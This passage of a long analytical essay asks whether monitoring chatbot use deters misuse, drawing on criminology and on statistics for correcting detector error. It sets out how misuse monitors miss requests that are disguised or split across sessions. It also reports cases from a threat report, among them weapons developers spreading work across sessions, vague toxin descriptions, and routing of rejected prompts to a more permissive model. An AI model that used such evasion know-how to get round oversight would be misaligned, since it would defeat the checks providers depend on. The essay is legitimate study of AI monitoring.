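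This comparison is limited, however, because researchers did not assign schemes to active or passive monitoring. Gaffney and colleagues note that 30 of the 34 British evaluations concerned active monitoring and the other four did not specify the type. British schemes also had much larger effects (1.26, a 21% fall), while the Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports no significant effect in the United States. Some of the apparent benefit of active monitoring may therefore be due to whatever else made British schemes work.

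Car parks present a similar problem, because all six car park schemes in the 2008 review combined cameras with other measures, such as better lighting, fences or security guards. In Hartlepool, thefts of vehicles fell by 59% in car parks with cameras and by 16% in those without, but the programme also included security staff, notices and new payment schemes. The advantage of the car parks with cameras shrank over time. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Can place-based crime prevention impacts be sustained over long durations?* that critics have long argued such gains are short-lived. The evaluations in the 2019 review lasted 17 months on average, so most of them could not settle whether the gains last.

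These figures also don't isolate deterrence. Cameras might frighten offenders, but they might also help the police arrest them, draw more passers-by into an area or remind drivers to lock their cars. The College of Policing points out that none of the evaluations tested these mechanisms. The 13% combines all the cameras' effects, including those an AI company would count as blocking or incapacitation.

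Cameras can also change how much crime the police hear about. In Cambridge, recorded crime fell by 14% in the area with cameras and by 27% in the comparison area, a difference that would suggest the cameras raised crime by 18%. But in interviews, the share of people who said they had been victims rose by three percentage points in both areas. Welsh and Farrington conclude that the cameras may have had no effect on crime but led people to report more of it, or the police to record more.

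### Cameras on officers and on roads

Street cameras mostly film strangers. Police body-worn cameras also record the officers wearing them, whom their employer can identify and discipline. If being identifiable were enough to change behaviour, these cameras should work well.

Studies of police body cameras have had mixed results. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies that compared officers with and without cameras. Complaints against officers fell by 16.6% (confidence interval 0.7% to 30.0%). Use of force fell by 6.8%, but the interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Assaults on officers and resistance to them rose by 15.9%, again with an interval that included no change.

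Even the fall in complaints has several possible explanations. Officers or members of the public may have behaved better, or people with a grievance may have decided not to complain once they knew a recording existed. An AI company would have the same difficulty interpreting a fall in user reports of abuse after it announced monitoring.

These averages may understate what cameras can do. Lum and colleagues warn that in many studies the cameras probably influenced officers in the comparison group too, which would make the groups look more alike. Their analysis also suggests that cameras may reduce the use of force more when officers have little freedom to switch them off.

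Results vary so much between studies that a company could defend almost any forecast by choosing which one to cite. *What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras in mental health*, a review of 52 studies in public services, lists one police study in which use of force fell by 61.4% and complaints by 91.3%, and another that found no significant change in use of force. In a randomised trial at English railway stations, the odds of an assault on staff were 47% lower when they wore cameras.

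Speed cameras are closer to an ideal deterrent, because a camera can record a number plate and a fine can follow almost automatically. *Voronoi-Based Heuristic Algorithms for Speed Camera Location Considering Area-Wide Influence* summarises before-and-after studies from countries including Norway, France, Rwanda and the United States, which consistently found lower speeds and fewer crashes. The benefit extended from a few hundred metres to several kilometres around a camera. Drivers evidently respond much more to the risk at a particular spot than to the general idea that speed limits are enforced.

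Red-light cameras show why a study should measure total harm as well as the monitored offence. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, describes one review in which these cameras reduced right-angle collisions by about 10% but rear-end collisions rose by 40%, perhaps because drivers braked harder. Another review found fewer crashes with casualties overall but had limited evidence on those two types of collision. The overview rated the first review's quality as critically low and the second's as moderate, so the rise in rear-end collisions is less certain than the overall fall in crashes with casualties.

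### What carries over to a chatbot

An AI provider can examine every request, because all of them pass through its servers. No town centre has camera coverage that complete, and in the public housing schemes that Welsh and Farrington reviewed, coverage ranged from 9% to 87% of the area. Coverage seems to matter, since a national British evaluation found larger effects where it was higher. But a chatbot user sees no camera or sign, and may know of the monitoring only from a policy page or a news story. Even a visible device can go unnoticed. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most members of the public did not remember whether the officer they had met was wearing a camera.

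Users also vary in how easily a provider can identify them. An employee with a company login is easy to identify, like a police officer with a body-worn camera, while someone with a free account and a disposable email address is harder to trace than a shoplifter on film. One would expect monitoring to deter the employee more, but even then the effect may be small, because officers in the body-worn camera studies were fully identifiable and still did not reliably use less force.

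Chatbot monitoring can respond faster than street cameras. Gaffney and colleagues describe English control rooms whose operators watched crimes take place and could only call the ordinary emergency number. A classifier can refuse a request within seconds. The refusal shows the user that software detected something, which may raise the perceived risk of a penalty. If no penalty follows, though, the user may learn only that the request needs rewording.

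The biggest difference between cameras and monitoring of AI use is how easily people can avoid them. A car thief who wants to avoid cameras has to find another car park, whereas a chatbot user can open another tab or download an open-weight model and run it where its developer cannot monitor it. The 2019 review found evidence of displacement in only six of the 50 studies that looked for it. That is reassuring for cameras on streets, but it is little evidence about the internet, because moving elsewhere takes more effort on a street.

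The effect of surveillance also depends on motive. Cameras reduced vehicle and property crime by 14% but had no clear effect on violence, which fits the idea that people weigh the risks of theft more carefully than those of a fight. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be smaller than it appears. Still, the pattern lends some support to the earlier point that monitoring should deter fraud more than threats typed in anger. Research on car theft and street robbery offers almost no guide to how monitoring would affect someone who spends months on a weapons project.

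### A starting range

If a provider introduces well-publicised monitoring on a general chatbot whose users had expected none, a reasonable starting estimate is that attempts at common, calculated misuse such as fraud will fall by about 9% on that service. The range around this estimate, from a 10% rise to a 25% fall, is a judgement meant to contain the true effect four times out of five.

The middle of the range is close to the 8% fall for cameras alone. Quick responses are a reason to expect something nearer the 15% for active schemes, but low visibility is a reason to expect something nearer the 2% for passive ones. The upper end is close to the falls found on public streets by studies with stronger designs. It is well below the 37% for car parks, where cameras were rarely the only measure and the stronger studies found no effect. A rise is possible because some users might treat a warning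 as a challenge, and because the results of camera schemes varied so much. The same rough calculation as before gives an 80% prediction interval for cameras from a 25% rise to a 38% fall. The range for chatbots is narrower because some of that spread reflects weak evaluations and changes in recording.

For threats made in a crisis, the central estimate of the deterrent effect should be close to zero. Total misuse, including misuse on other services, should fall less than misuse on the monitored service.

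The fraud notice at sign-up in the earlier example had to cut the share of users attempting fraud by at least a fifth. This range implies that it has about a one in five chance of doing so. That estimate is too high, because the range describes the effect of introducing monitoring, while the notice only publicises monitoring that already exists.

The starting range also helps in interpreting a surprising result. Suppose a small study finds a 50% fall, with a confidence interval from 1% to 75%. If one treats the starting range as a normal distribution on the logarithmic scale and averages it with the study's result, weighting each by its precision, the best estimate rises from 9% to 17%. A company that announced a 50% fall would probably be greatly overstating the effect, even if its study was honest and statistically significant.

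Effects of this size are hard to detect. A before-and-after study with a comparison group needs roughly 2,900 attempts in each of its four counts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall, even if those counts vary only by chance. For a 20% fall, it needs about 670 in each. A provider that confirms 50 attempts a month in each group would need almost five years before the change, and the same again after it, to reach 2,900 in each count.

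## Counting misuse without confusing it with detection

A study that counts misuse attempts before and after a change in monitoring assumes that the provider was equally likely to notice an attempt in both periods. That is rarely true. Leaving false alarms aside, the number in the provider's records is a product of two things:

recorded misuse = real misuse × chance of noticing it

Better monitoring raises the chance of noticing misuse and, if it deters anyone, lowers the amount of misuse. Suppose an upgrade cuts fraud attempts by 9%, which is plausible given the effect of street cameras on crime, and raises the share the provider notices from 50% to 55%. The number of recorded attempts then hardly changes (0.91 × 1.10 = 1.00), so the deterrent effect doesn't appear in the records.

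### Police records and victim surveys

Criminologists know this problem well because England and Wales measure crime in two ways. The police record the offences they learn about, and a large household survey asks people whether they have been victims and whether they told the police. Dividing the police count by the survey's estimate of reported crimes gives the share of reported crimes that the police record.

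That share can change quickly. The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) puts it at 0.67 for theft from the person in 2002/3, 0.5 in 2014/15 and 0.75 in 2016/17. Even if people had reported the same number of thefts, police figures would have risen by half between 2014/15 and 2016/17. *Conflicting trends in violent crime* examines a similar conflict, in which violence rose in police data but fell in the survey. The survey also has weaknesses, and the UK Statistics Authority has at times withdrawn its quality approval from both sources.

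Changes in how much crime the police record can greatly distort deterrence research. *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All* (Vollaard and Hamed, 2012) compared police statistics with a victim survey across 21 areas between 2001 and 2008. More police reduced crime, but they also increased the share of crime, particularly violent crime, that entered police statistics. The two sources gave similar estimates of the effect on property crime but different ones for violence. Vollaard and Hamed's earlier working paper, *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime* (2009), traced the difference to how the police recorded violent incidents, not to how often the public reported them. A researcher with only the police data would have underestimated how much extra police reduce violence.

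AI companies have no victim survey to check their records against. Someone who asks a chatbot for a phishing message has little reason to tell an interviewer about it, and the person who receives the message usually can't tell which model wrote it.

Without such a check, readers can easily mistake a change in detection for a change in behaviour. NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the increase in 2025 came from Amazon, which submitted 1.1 million reports after scanning images and videos from the public web that it intended to use as training data. Stanford CIS, an internet policy centre at Stanford Law School, notes that early accounts of the increase did not explain what Amazon's reports contained. Amazon's reports were not about people misusing AI,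 and after human review the company judged 99.60% of the reports from its training data to be false positives.

### A fall in misuse that looks like a rise

Suppose a provider has 100,000 sessions a month, of which 1.0% involve misuse. Its detector flags half of the misuse sessions, a sensitivity of 50%. The provider then upgrades its monitoring and tells its users. Misuse falls to 0.8% of sessions and sensitivity rises to 90%. Specificity, the share of innocent sessions left unflagged, stays at 99.5%.

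| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with misuse | 1,000 | 800 | 20% fall |
| Misuse sessions flagged | 500 | 720 | 44% rise |
| Innocent sessions flagged | 495 | 496 | Almost none |
| All flags | 995 | 1,216 | 22% rise |

The flagged share rises from about 1.0% to 1.2% of sessions even though misuse has fallen by a fifth. Careful human review makes the error larger. If reviewers dismissed every false alarm, the provider would see confirmed cases rise from 500 to 720 and might conclude that announcing the monitoring had provoked more misuse.

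The error can also flatter the provider. If it cuts its review staff, recorded misuse falls and the monitoring looks like a successful deterrent.

### Correcting the count

If the provider knows how often its detector errs, it can work back from the flags to the misuse. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. The flagged share combines correct flags and false ones:

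flagged share = misuse × sensitivity + (1 − misuse) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for misuse gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

misuse = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the flags that the detector would raise if nobody misused the service. The bottom line measures how much likelier the detector is to flag misuse than innocent use. In the example, the correction recovers the true figures:

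before: (0.00995 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.010

after: (0.01216 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.008

The correction works here because the example gives the exact error rates. In practice the provider has to estimate them, and when misuse is rare, a tiny error in the estimate of specificity can reverse the conclusion. The next table applies the correction to the same flags, using the right sensitivities but different assumptions about specificity.

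| Assumed specificity | Misuse before | Misuse after | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | −0.01% | 0.24% | Impossible starting value |
| 99.2% | 0.40% | 0.47% | 18% rise |
| 99.5% (correct) | 1.00% | 0.80% | 20% fall |
| 99.9% | 1.79% | 1.24% | 31% fall |

Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible estimate means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. An analyst who assumed 99.0% would therefore know that something was wrong, but one who assumed 99.2% would get two believable numbers and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

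To estimate specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, the provider would need people to check the detector's output on about 19,000 innocent sessions. Checking only 1,000 would leave a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, too wide to rule out the 99.2% specificity that would reverse the result.

A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how a small validation study can make a corrected rate imprecise. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, which is based on only 32 people without HIV.

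Measuring the detector's errors once and using them for both periods can reverse the result. In the example above, applying the first month's 50% sensitivity to the second month would turn a 20% fall into a 45% rise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same kind of reversal when language models graded other models' answers. In one comparison, using shared error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The correction divides by a quantity called Youden's J, which for one grader was 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. The bias from mismatched error rates grows in proportion to 1/J, so it is largest for poor detectors.

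A deterrence study should therefore estimate sensitivity and specificity separately before and after the change, and separately for monitored and unmonitored groups. Separate estimates add uncertainty. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two versions of a chatbot test separately, the difference between them could have been anywhere from −0.146 to +0.197.

A count of zero needs the same care. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a language model checking AI agents for faults caught only about a fifth of them, and argues that a report of no faults is uninformative about the true rate without independent human data. That is right if the model's sensitivity is unknown. But if sensitivity is 20%, zero flags in 10,000 randomly chosen sessions would put misuse below about 0.15% of sessions, with 95% confidence.

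### How well current detectors perform

Published tests are a starting point for estimating sensitivity and specificity, but the figures depend heavily on what the testers count. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested an activation probe that Reflection AI built to detect cyber misuse of its Beam model. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal state as the model processes each piece of text. The researchers compared the probe with several text monitors, including one that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the conversation.

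The test sessions were long, and the researchers divided each into chunks containing one request, action or explanation. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a separate dataset, then repeated this with a limit of 1%.

| Result on the test sessions | Activation probe | Kimi K3 text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged, 5% limit | 93.1% | 72.7% |
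| Harmful sessions flagged, 5% limit | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged, 5% limit | 5.44% | 5.85% |
| Harmful sessions flagged, 1% limit | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% limit, the probe leads by 20 points on chunks but by only 1.5 points on whole sessions. A harmful session contained about nine harmful chunks on average, so a monitor that missed one had several more chances to catch the session. The chunk figure matters for blocking, where the detector has to act at the right moment. Someone counting sessions needs to use the session figure in the Rogan-Gladen formula, not the chunk figure of 93.1%.

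The comparison also favours the probe because a language model labelled the chunks by working through a list of policy questions, and the probe, unlike Kimi K3, was trained on labels from that process. The labels also contain errors. When the researchers looked at chunks that the probe had flagged and the labeller had called harmless, many of those from otherwise harmful sessions appeared harmful.

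Even the better detector would produce mostly false alarms on ordinary traffic. If 1% of 100,000 sessions involved misuse, the probe's rates at the 5% limit would produce about 6,300 flags, and only 15% of them would be correct.

The probe's specificity also varies with the kind of session. At the same threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, 6.93% of harmless sessions from real deployments and 19.3% of harmless sessions from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. A provider whose customers did more coding one month would see fewer flags even if misuse stayed the same.

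Benchmarks cannot fill this gap, because their designers choose how much misuse to include. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts, some involving users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. On these split requests, monitors that judged the AI agent's actions scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. But all the monitors were poor at finding the point in the conversation where the harm occurred. The researchers caution that benchmark results probably overstate real safety, since attackers can invent methods the benchmark lacks.

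Detectors have also changed quickly. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* tested commercial monitoring products in early 2025 and found that none detected more than 80% of harmful requests in every category. Some caught almost no direct questions about weapons or hacking. The test sets differ too much to compare these results exactly with those from 2026, but any company that has upgraded its detector since early 2025 should expect to record more misuse even if the actual amount hasn't changed.

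### Getting a better count

The simplest improvement is to freeze the detector. The provider takes one version with one threshold and runs it over stored logs from before and after the change. If its error rates are the same in both periods, then:

change in flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in misuse

In the worked example, running the 90% detector over both months would flag 1.40% of sessions before and 1.22% after. The measured rate now falls, as it should, but a 20% fall in misuse looks like 13% because the rate of false flags barely changes. The Rogan-Gladen correction can recover the full 20%.

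A frozen detector needs old logs to run on. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days can apply it only to the last 30 days, but keeping conversations longer exposes every user to leaks and legal demands. A text monitor can run directly on a stored conversation, while an activation probe requires the provider to run the conversation through the model again.

A frozen detector's accuracy can still change as use of the service changes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that earlier probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. The problem is worse when users conceal their intentions. Suppose that misuse stays at 1.0% after the announcement but people disguise their requests, cutting the frozen detector's sensitivity from 90% to 70%. An analyst who still assumed 90% would estimate misuse at 0.78% and report a 22% fall,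 which looks almost the same as a real 20% fall even though nobody was deterred.

A partial check is to run a second detector, one better at spotting disguised misuse, on the records from both periods. If the fall in detected misuse shrinks, concealment probably explains some of it. If it doesn't, people may still be using disguises that fool both detectors.

Reviewers can read sessions chosen at random, whether or not software flagged them. This avoids the detector's errors but takes a lot of time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in misuse from 1.0% to 0.8% of sessions, reviewers would need about 35,000 sessions from each period. At three minutes each, reading all 70,000 would take 3,500 hours, mostly spent on innocent people's conversations.

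Reading every flagged session and a random sample of the rest is more efficient. In the first month of the example, reviewers would find 500 cases among the 995 flagged sessions and perhaps 25 more in a sample of 5,000 unflagged ones. Each of those 25 represents about 20 sessions, so the estimated total is roughly 1,000, with a margin of error of about 200. With the better detector, the same effort would give an estimate of 800, plus or minus about 80. Reviewers can also use the missed cases to estimate the detector's sensitivity on real traffic.

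Fiedler describes prediction-powered inference, another way to combine the two kinds of evidence. The provider takes the misuse rate in a random, human-labelled sample and adjusts it if the detector flags a larger or smaller share of that sample than of the whole log. The method needs fresh labels for each group or period, but it works better with a weak detector than the Rogan-Gladen correction does.

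Human readers also make mistakes, especially on difficult cases. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on faults in industrial machinery, reports that in a blind test of hard examples, reviewers wrongly saw a fault in 58% of the normal cases. Readers who see one session at a time can also miss a project spread over many. Sampling whole accounts helps, unless the user splits the project across several accounts.

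**Planting test accounts.** A provider can also have staff pose as ordinary users and attempt misuse, then count how many of their accounts the detector flags. If it flags 140 of 200, its estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a range of about 64% to 76%. If the reviewers don't know which accounts are fake, the exercise tests every step from flag to ban. Staff have to build believable accounts, exclude the planted attempts from the misuse count and ensure that reviewers don't report colleagues to the police.

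This method is limited because testers can plant only the misuse they think of. At the 1% limit, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 92.1% of the harmful sessions generated by their automated attacker but only 72.7% of those from real deployments. Using the first rate to correct a count of misuse caught in real deployments would underestimate misuse by 21%, as much as the entire effect in the worked example. If real users get better at hiding misuse and the planted accounts do not, the gap grows and the provider mistakes the resulting drop in its count for deterrence.

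**Comparing two detectors.** Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching and marking some, returning them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate how much misuse two detectors both miss:

total misuse = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose one detector finds 500 cases, another finds 300, and 150 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 500 × 300 / 150, or 1,000. People must first remove false alarms, which would inflate the lists.

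The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. But two classifiers trained on similar data tend to catch the same obvious requests. If the overlap were 250 instead of 150, the estimate would be only 600. Less similar sources would be better, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page names several: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. But if investigators use a lead from one source to search the others, the resulting lists aren't independent either.

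Concealment is especially damaging here because it may hide some cases from both detectors. If it hides 300 of 1,000 misuse sessions from both, the method estimates 700, which looks like a 30% fall in misuse.

Records from outside the platform, such as fraud losses, phishing complaints and malware infections, come closest to a victim survey. A victim loses the same money whether or not the criminal disguised a request to a chatbot, so these figures don't fall merely because users learn to fool the detector. They have their own recording problems, as Amazon's reports showed, and concealment makes it harder to link a crime to a particular AI service.

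The main difficulty with measuring outcomes outside the company, such as total fraud, is that misuse of one model may account for very little of them. If criminals use the model in 2% of frauds, and monitoring prevents a fifth of those, total fraud falls by 0.4%, which is far too little to distinguish from changes with other causes. Outside outcomes also exclude attempts that the model refused, and they don't separate deterrence from the effects of blocking and bans. They are most useful when misuse leaves a recognisable trace, such as malware containing code from a known operation.

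### Reading a company's threat report as data

The detailed accounts that companies publish of the misuse they find are a natural place to look for a trend. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biology, conventional weapons and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

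Anthropic chose the cases because they were the most notable and novel, and says they aren't typical. It found them in different ways. A classifier blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A tip from an outside group led Anthropic to discover a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic found most of the weapons projects through internal investigations. It does not estimate how much misuse each of these methods misses.

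The report's figures cover different things over different periods. A dating-app operation used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. A single hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by Alibaba. The report gives no total number of users, sessions or exchanges for the same periods, so readers can't convert these counts into rates or tell whether even the 151 million exchanges were a rising or falling share of traffic.

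Anthropic came closer to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But its report doesn't include the number of accounts searched, how many of the 35 were a concern, or any earlier search for comparison.

A larger set of cases would have the same problem. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts can show what detected attackers do and how their methods change. But automated safeguards or investigators caught all of them, so the data can't be used to estimate how many attackers went undetected.

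Even comparing one report with the next is risky. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers to find and block work on explosives and other weapons. If its next report contains more weapons cases, the new classifiers could account for the entire increase.

An absence of cases is also hard to interpret. Apart from one distillation attempt, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Fear of detection may have deterred people, but Anthropic also restricts access to Mythos. Its filters may have blocked attempts at misuse, or it may have missed them. One episode suggests blocking. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results, and turned to models it thought had weaker safeguards.

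The report is better evidence of concealment. Developers of guided weapons in Yemen spread their work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the work's purpose. A researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The developers of a platform for virologists wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject went to a more permissive model instead. When this routing works, Anthropic's classifiers have less to block, and its logs look the same as if the virologists had given up.

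## Finding out who knows of the monitoring and who changes behaviour

A provider can learn from an accurate count that misuse fell, but not why. If the reason was deterrence, the provider must have monitored use, users must have heard about it and raised their estimate of the chance of getting caught, and some of them must have given up an attempt as a result.

Suppose 1,000 people would attempt fraud on a service next month. If 40% of them hear about new monitoring, half of those come to think detection is more likely, and a fifth of that group decide against fraud, the monitoring deters 40 people (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2), or 4%. A provider that knew only the 4% figure could not tell whether the others had never heard of the monitoring or had heard of it and were not afraid. A clearer notice might help, but only if they had not heard.

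Some people's estimates may also fall. A user who had assumed that staff read everything could relax after learning that OpenAI made little more than 200 police referrals in a quarter.

Barnum, Pogarsky and Nagin (2021) point out in *Sanction risk perceptions, coherence, and deterrence* that studies of policing consistently find that crime responds to the real risk of arrest, but usually assume, without testing, that offenders' perceptions of that risk are the reason. This assumption is tolerable for a police car on a street corner, which people can see, but poor for monitoring software that nobody sees.

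### What users can find out

Chatbots give users few hints that their conversations may be monitored. According to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, only Google's Gemini prominently warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Policy pages add only a little. For *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) read 27 public documents from six US companies. None gave the specific facts that lead the company to report a user to the police, or said whether it tells the user afterwards. Only OpenAI stated that people decide whether to report.

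A user who asks the chatbot about monitoring may be reassured by an incomplete answer. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a study in which Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno asked several chatbots who decides to involve the police. Two versions of Claude answered that the model has no way to flag a conversation. One added that police involvement would typically require a court order or something similar, though companies sometimes report serious content voluntarily. The statement about flagging is accurate for the model but leaves out the company's separate software, which can flag the conversation.

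Surveys suggest that many people know little about how companies handle AI chats. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* reports the search company's June 2026 survey of 1,944 US adults. Only 25% knew that the authorities can subpoena AI chats, and 43% knew none of six facts about how companies store, review and disclose them. Among active AI users, about a third knew none.

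Human review was one of the six facts, but DuckDuckGo gives no separate figure for it. Someone in the better-informed 57% might have known only that paid accounts often have stronger privacy. PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* also notes that DuckDuckGo has an interest in the result because it sells a private chat service, and that DuckDuckGo's summary is less precise about some findings than its detailed account. The survey is enough to show that a provider can't take awareness for granted, but it can't supply the 40% in the example above.

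Secrecy about thresholds might help deterrence. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) suggests that ambiguity about the chance of detection may raise the risk people perceive. But secrecy can only deter users who know they might be monitored, and it gives lawful users the same reason to worry.

### How people learn the odds

Perceived risk often bears little relation to actual risk. In 2005, the criminologist Gary Kleck and colleagues compared how likely 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States thought punishment was with the actual punishment rates in their counties, and found essentially no relationship.

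Apel is somewhat more hopeful in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime*. People have a general but imperfect idea of the punishments the law allows, and they notice changes in enforcement, especially of things they do themselves. Both findings could be right, since burglars have a reason to know the arrest rate for burglary that most residents lack. For a chatbot provider, this means the average user's beliefs matter less than those of people tempted to misuse the service, who are a small part of any ordinary survey.

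Experience only slowly changes how likely people think they are to get caught. Anwar and Loughran (2011), in *Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders*, found that being arrested after committing one crime raised an offender's perceived chance of getting caught by 6.3%, compared with escaping arrest. Schubert and Mulvey, in *On Deterrence*, give an earlier figure of about 5% per arrest from the same research, and report that young people who got away with a crime lowered their estimates. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga found a similar pattern in a survey that followed high-risk young people in Denver, whose beliefs also depended on what they saw happen to friends.

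These studies treat offenders as Bayesian learners, who combine what they already believed with each new experience. A simple version of the model, applied to a chatbot, starts with a user who believes that the chance of a penalty is a/n, where n measures how much experience lies behind the belief. After another attempt, the belief becomes:

(a + 1) / (n + 1) if a penalty follows

a / (n + 1) if nothing happens

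The table compares two imaginary users who both start at 20%.

| | Newcomer (n = 10) | Experienced user (n = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| After one penalty | 27% | 21% |
| After one attempt without a penalty | 18% | 20% |
| After ten attempts without a penalty | 10% | 18% |

If a person believes the risk of a penalty is p, (1 − p)/p escapes cancel the effect of one penalty on that belief. At 20%, that is four escapes. Beliefs therefore move towards the real rate, and a provider that penalises 5% of attempts can't keep regular offenders believing the risk is 20% for long, so a frightening reputation should work best on people who have never attempted misuse.

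People may not learn in such an orderly way, however. In *Arrested Development* (2016), the criminologists Justin Pickett and Sean Patrick Roche urge researchers to find out where perceptions of punishment come from, and to take seriously the possibility that they are partly intuitive judgements shaped by mental shortcuts. If so, one vivid arrest story might change beliefs more than a year of published ban statistics, though its effect might also fade faster.

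Hjalmarsson's study of young men and the adult courts suggested that even a real change in belief may not change behaviour. A provider therefore has to measure beliefs and behaviour separately.

### Asking users what they expect

A survey can cover most of the chain. These sample questions use the bank impersonation example from earlier.

| What it measures | Question |
|---|---|
| Awareness without a prompt | After you finish a conversation with this chatbot, what do you think happens to it? |
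| Awareness with a prompt | Which of these does the company do? (a) Software checks conversations for rule-breaking. (b) Staff read some conversations. (c) Staff phone a random sample of users each month. (d) Don't know. |
| Chance of detection | Imagine 100 people who each ask this chatbot for a message pretending to be from their victim's bank. How many would the company notice? |
| Chance of a penalty | Of those it noticed, how many would lose their accounts? How many would it report to the police? |
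| Ease of identification | If the company wanted to know who you are, how hard would it be to find out? |
| Cost of a ban | If the company closed your account, how long would it take you to find a chatbot that is just as useful? |
| Behaviour | In the past 30 days, have you decided not to ask a chatbot something because of who might see it? What was it about? |

The monthly phone call is an invented option. If 10% of respondents tick it, some of those who tick human review are probably guessing too. The unprompted question has to come first because the later questions reveal the answer. For the same reason, the researchers should survey new people each time.

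A survey can ask how many of 100 imaginary people who misuse an AI service the company would notice and how many it would ban. The provider can then compare the answers with its own records. If the typical respondent thinks the company would notice 40 and ban 20, the perceived certainty of a ban is 20%. The provider can estimate the real figure by planting test accounts. If that figure is 5%, any deterrent effect depends on an overestimate that regular offenders will gradually correct. Respondents may think they are harder to catch than most people, so it helps to ask about their own chances too.

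An outside organisation should run the survey and keep the answers from the provider, because people who worry about monitoring are unlikely to be honest with the company that monitors them.

**List experiments.** Some people will lie even to an outside researcher, and a list experiment gives them less reason to. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and shows each group a list of statements. Respondents say only how many of the statements are true of them, not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal." The other group sees the same four and a fifth: "I dropped a plan to use a chatbot for a scam because the company might catch me."

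share who agree with the fifth = average count with five − average count with four

If the averages are 1.86 and 1.80, the estimate is 6%. Researchers can tell that a particular person agreed only if that person answers "five", so they choose harmless statements that hardly anyone would find all true.

This privacy requires a much larger sample. If counts have a standard deviation of 1, a survey with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of almost 9 percentage points, so the true rate behind the 6% estimate could easily be zero. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 19,200 people in each group, while a direct question would need around 540 people in total. The method also assumes that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how people count the other four. It is most useful for checking the answers to a direct question in a very large survey, and nearly useless for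 rare kinds of misuse.

Committed offenders are unlikely to answer surveys, but some discuss their methods online. Researchers can collect posts from forums where people trade jailbreaks or stolen accounts, then have two readers sort them, without seeing the dates, by what the writer believes about the risk of being caught and recommends doing about it. A shift from "nobody checks" to "use a new account each time" would show that these users take the risk more seriously but have responded by concealing misuse instead of stopping.

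People who give up misuse tend to stop posting about it, so those still posting on a forum are mostly people whom monitoring failed to deter. Researchers can partly correct for this by tracking regular posters and checking whether more than usual stop posting after a publicised arrest, though some will have moved to a private channel. Interviewers can ask people what they were thinking when they decided whether to go ahead. Users who appeal against a ban and people convicted of online fraud are fairly easy to find, but they have all been caught, so a researcher would also want to ask them for introductions to people who haven't been.

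### Anthropic's reports to the police

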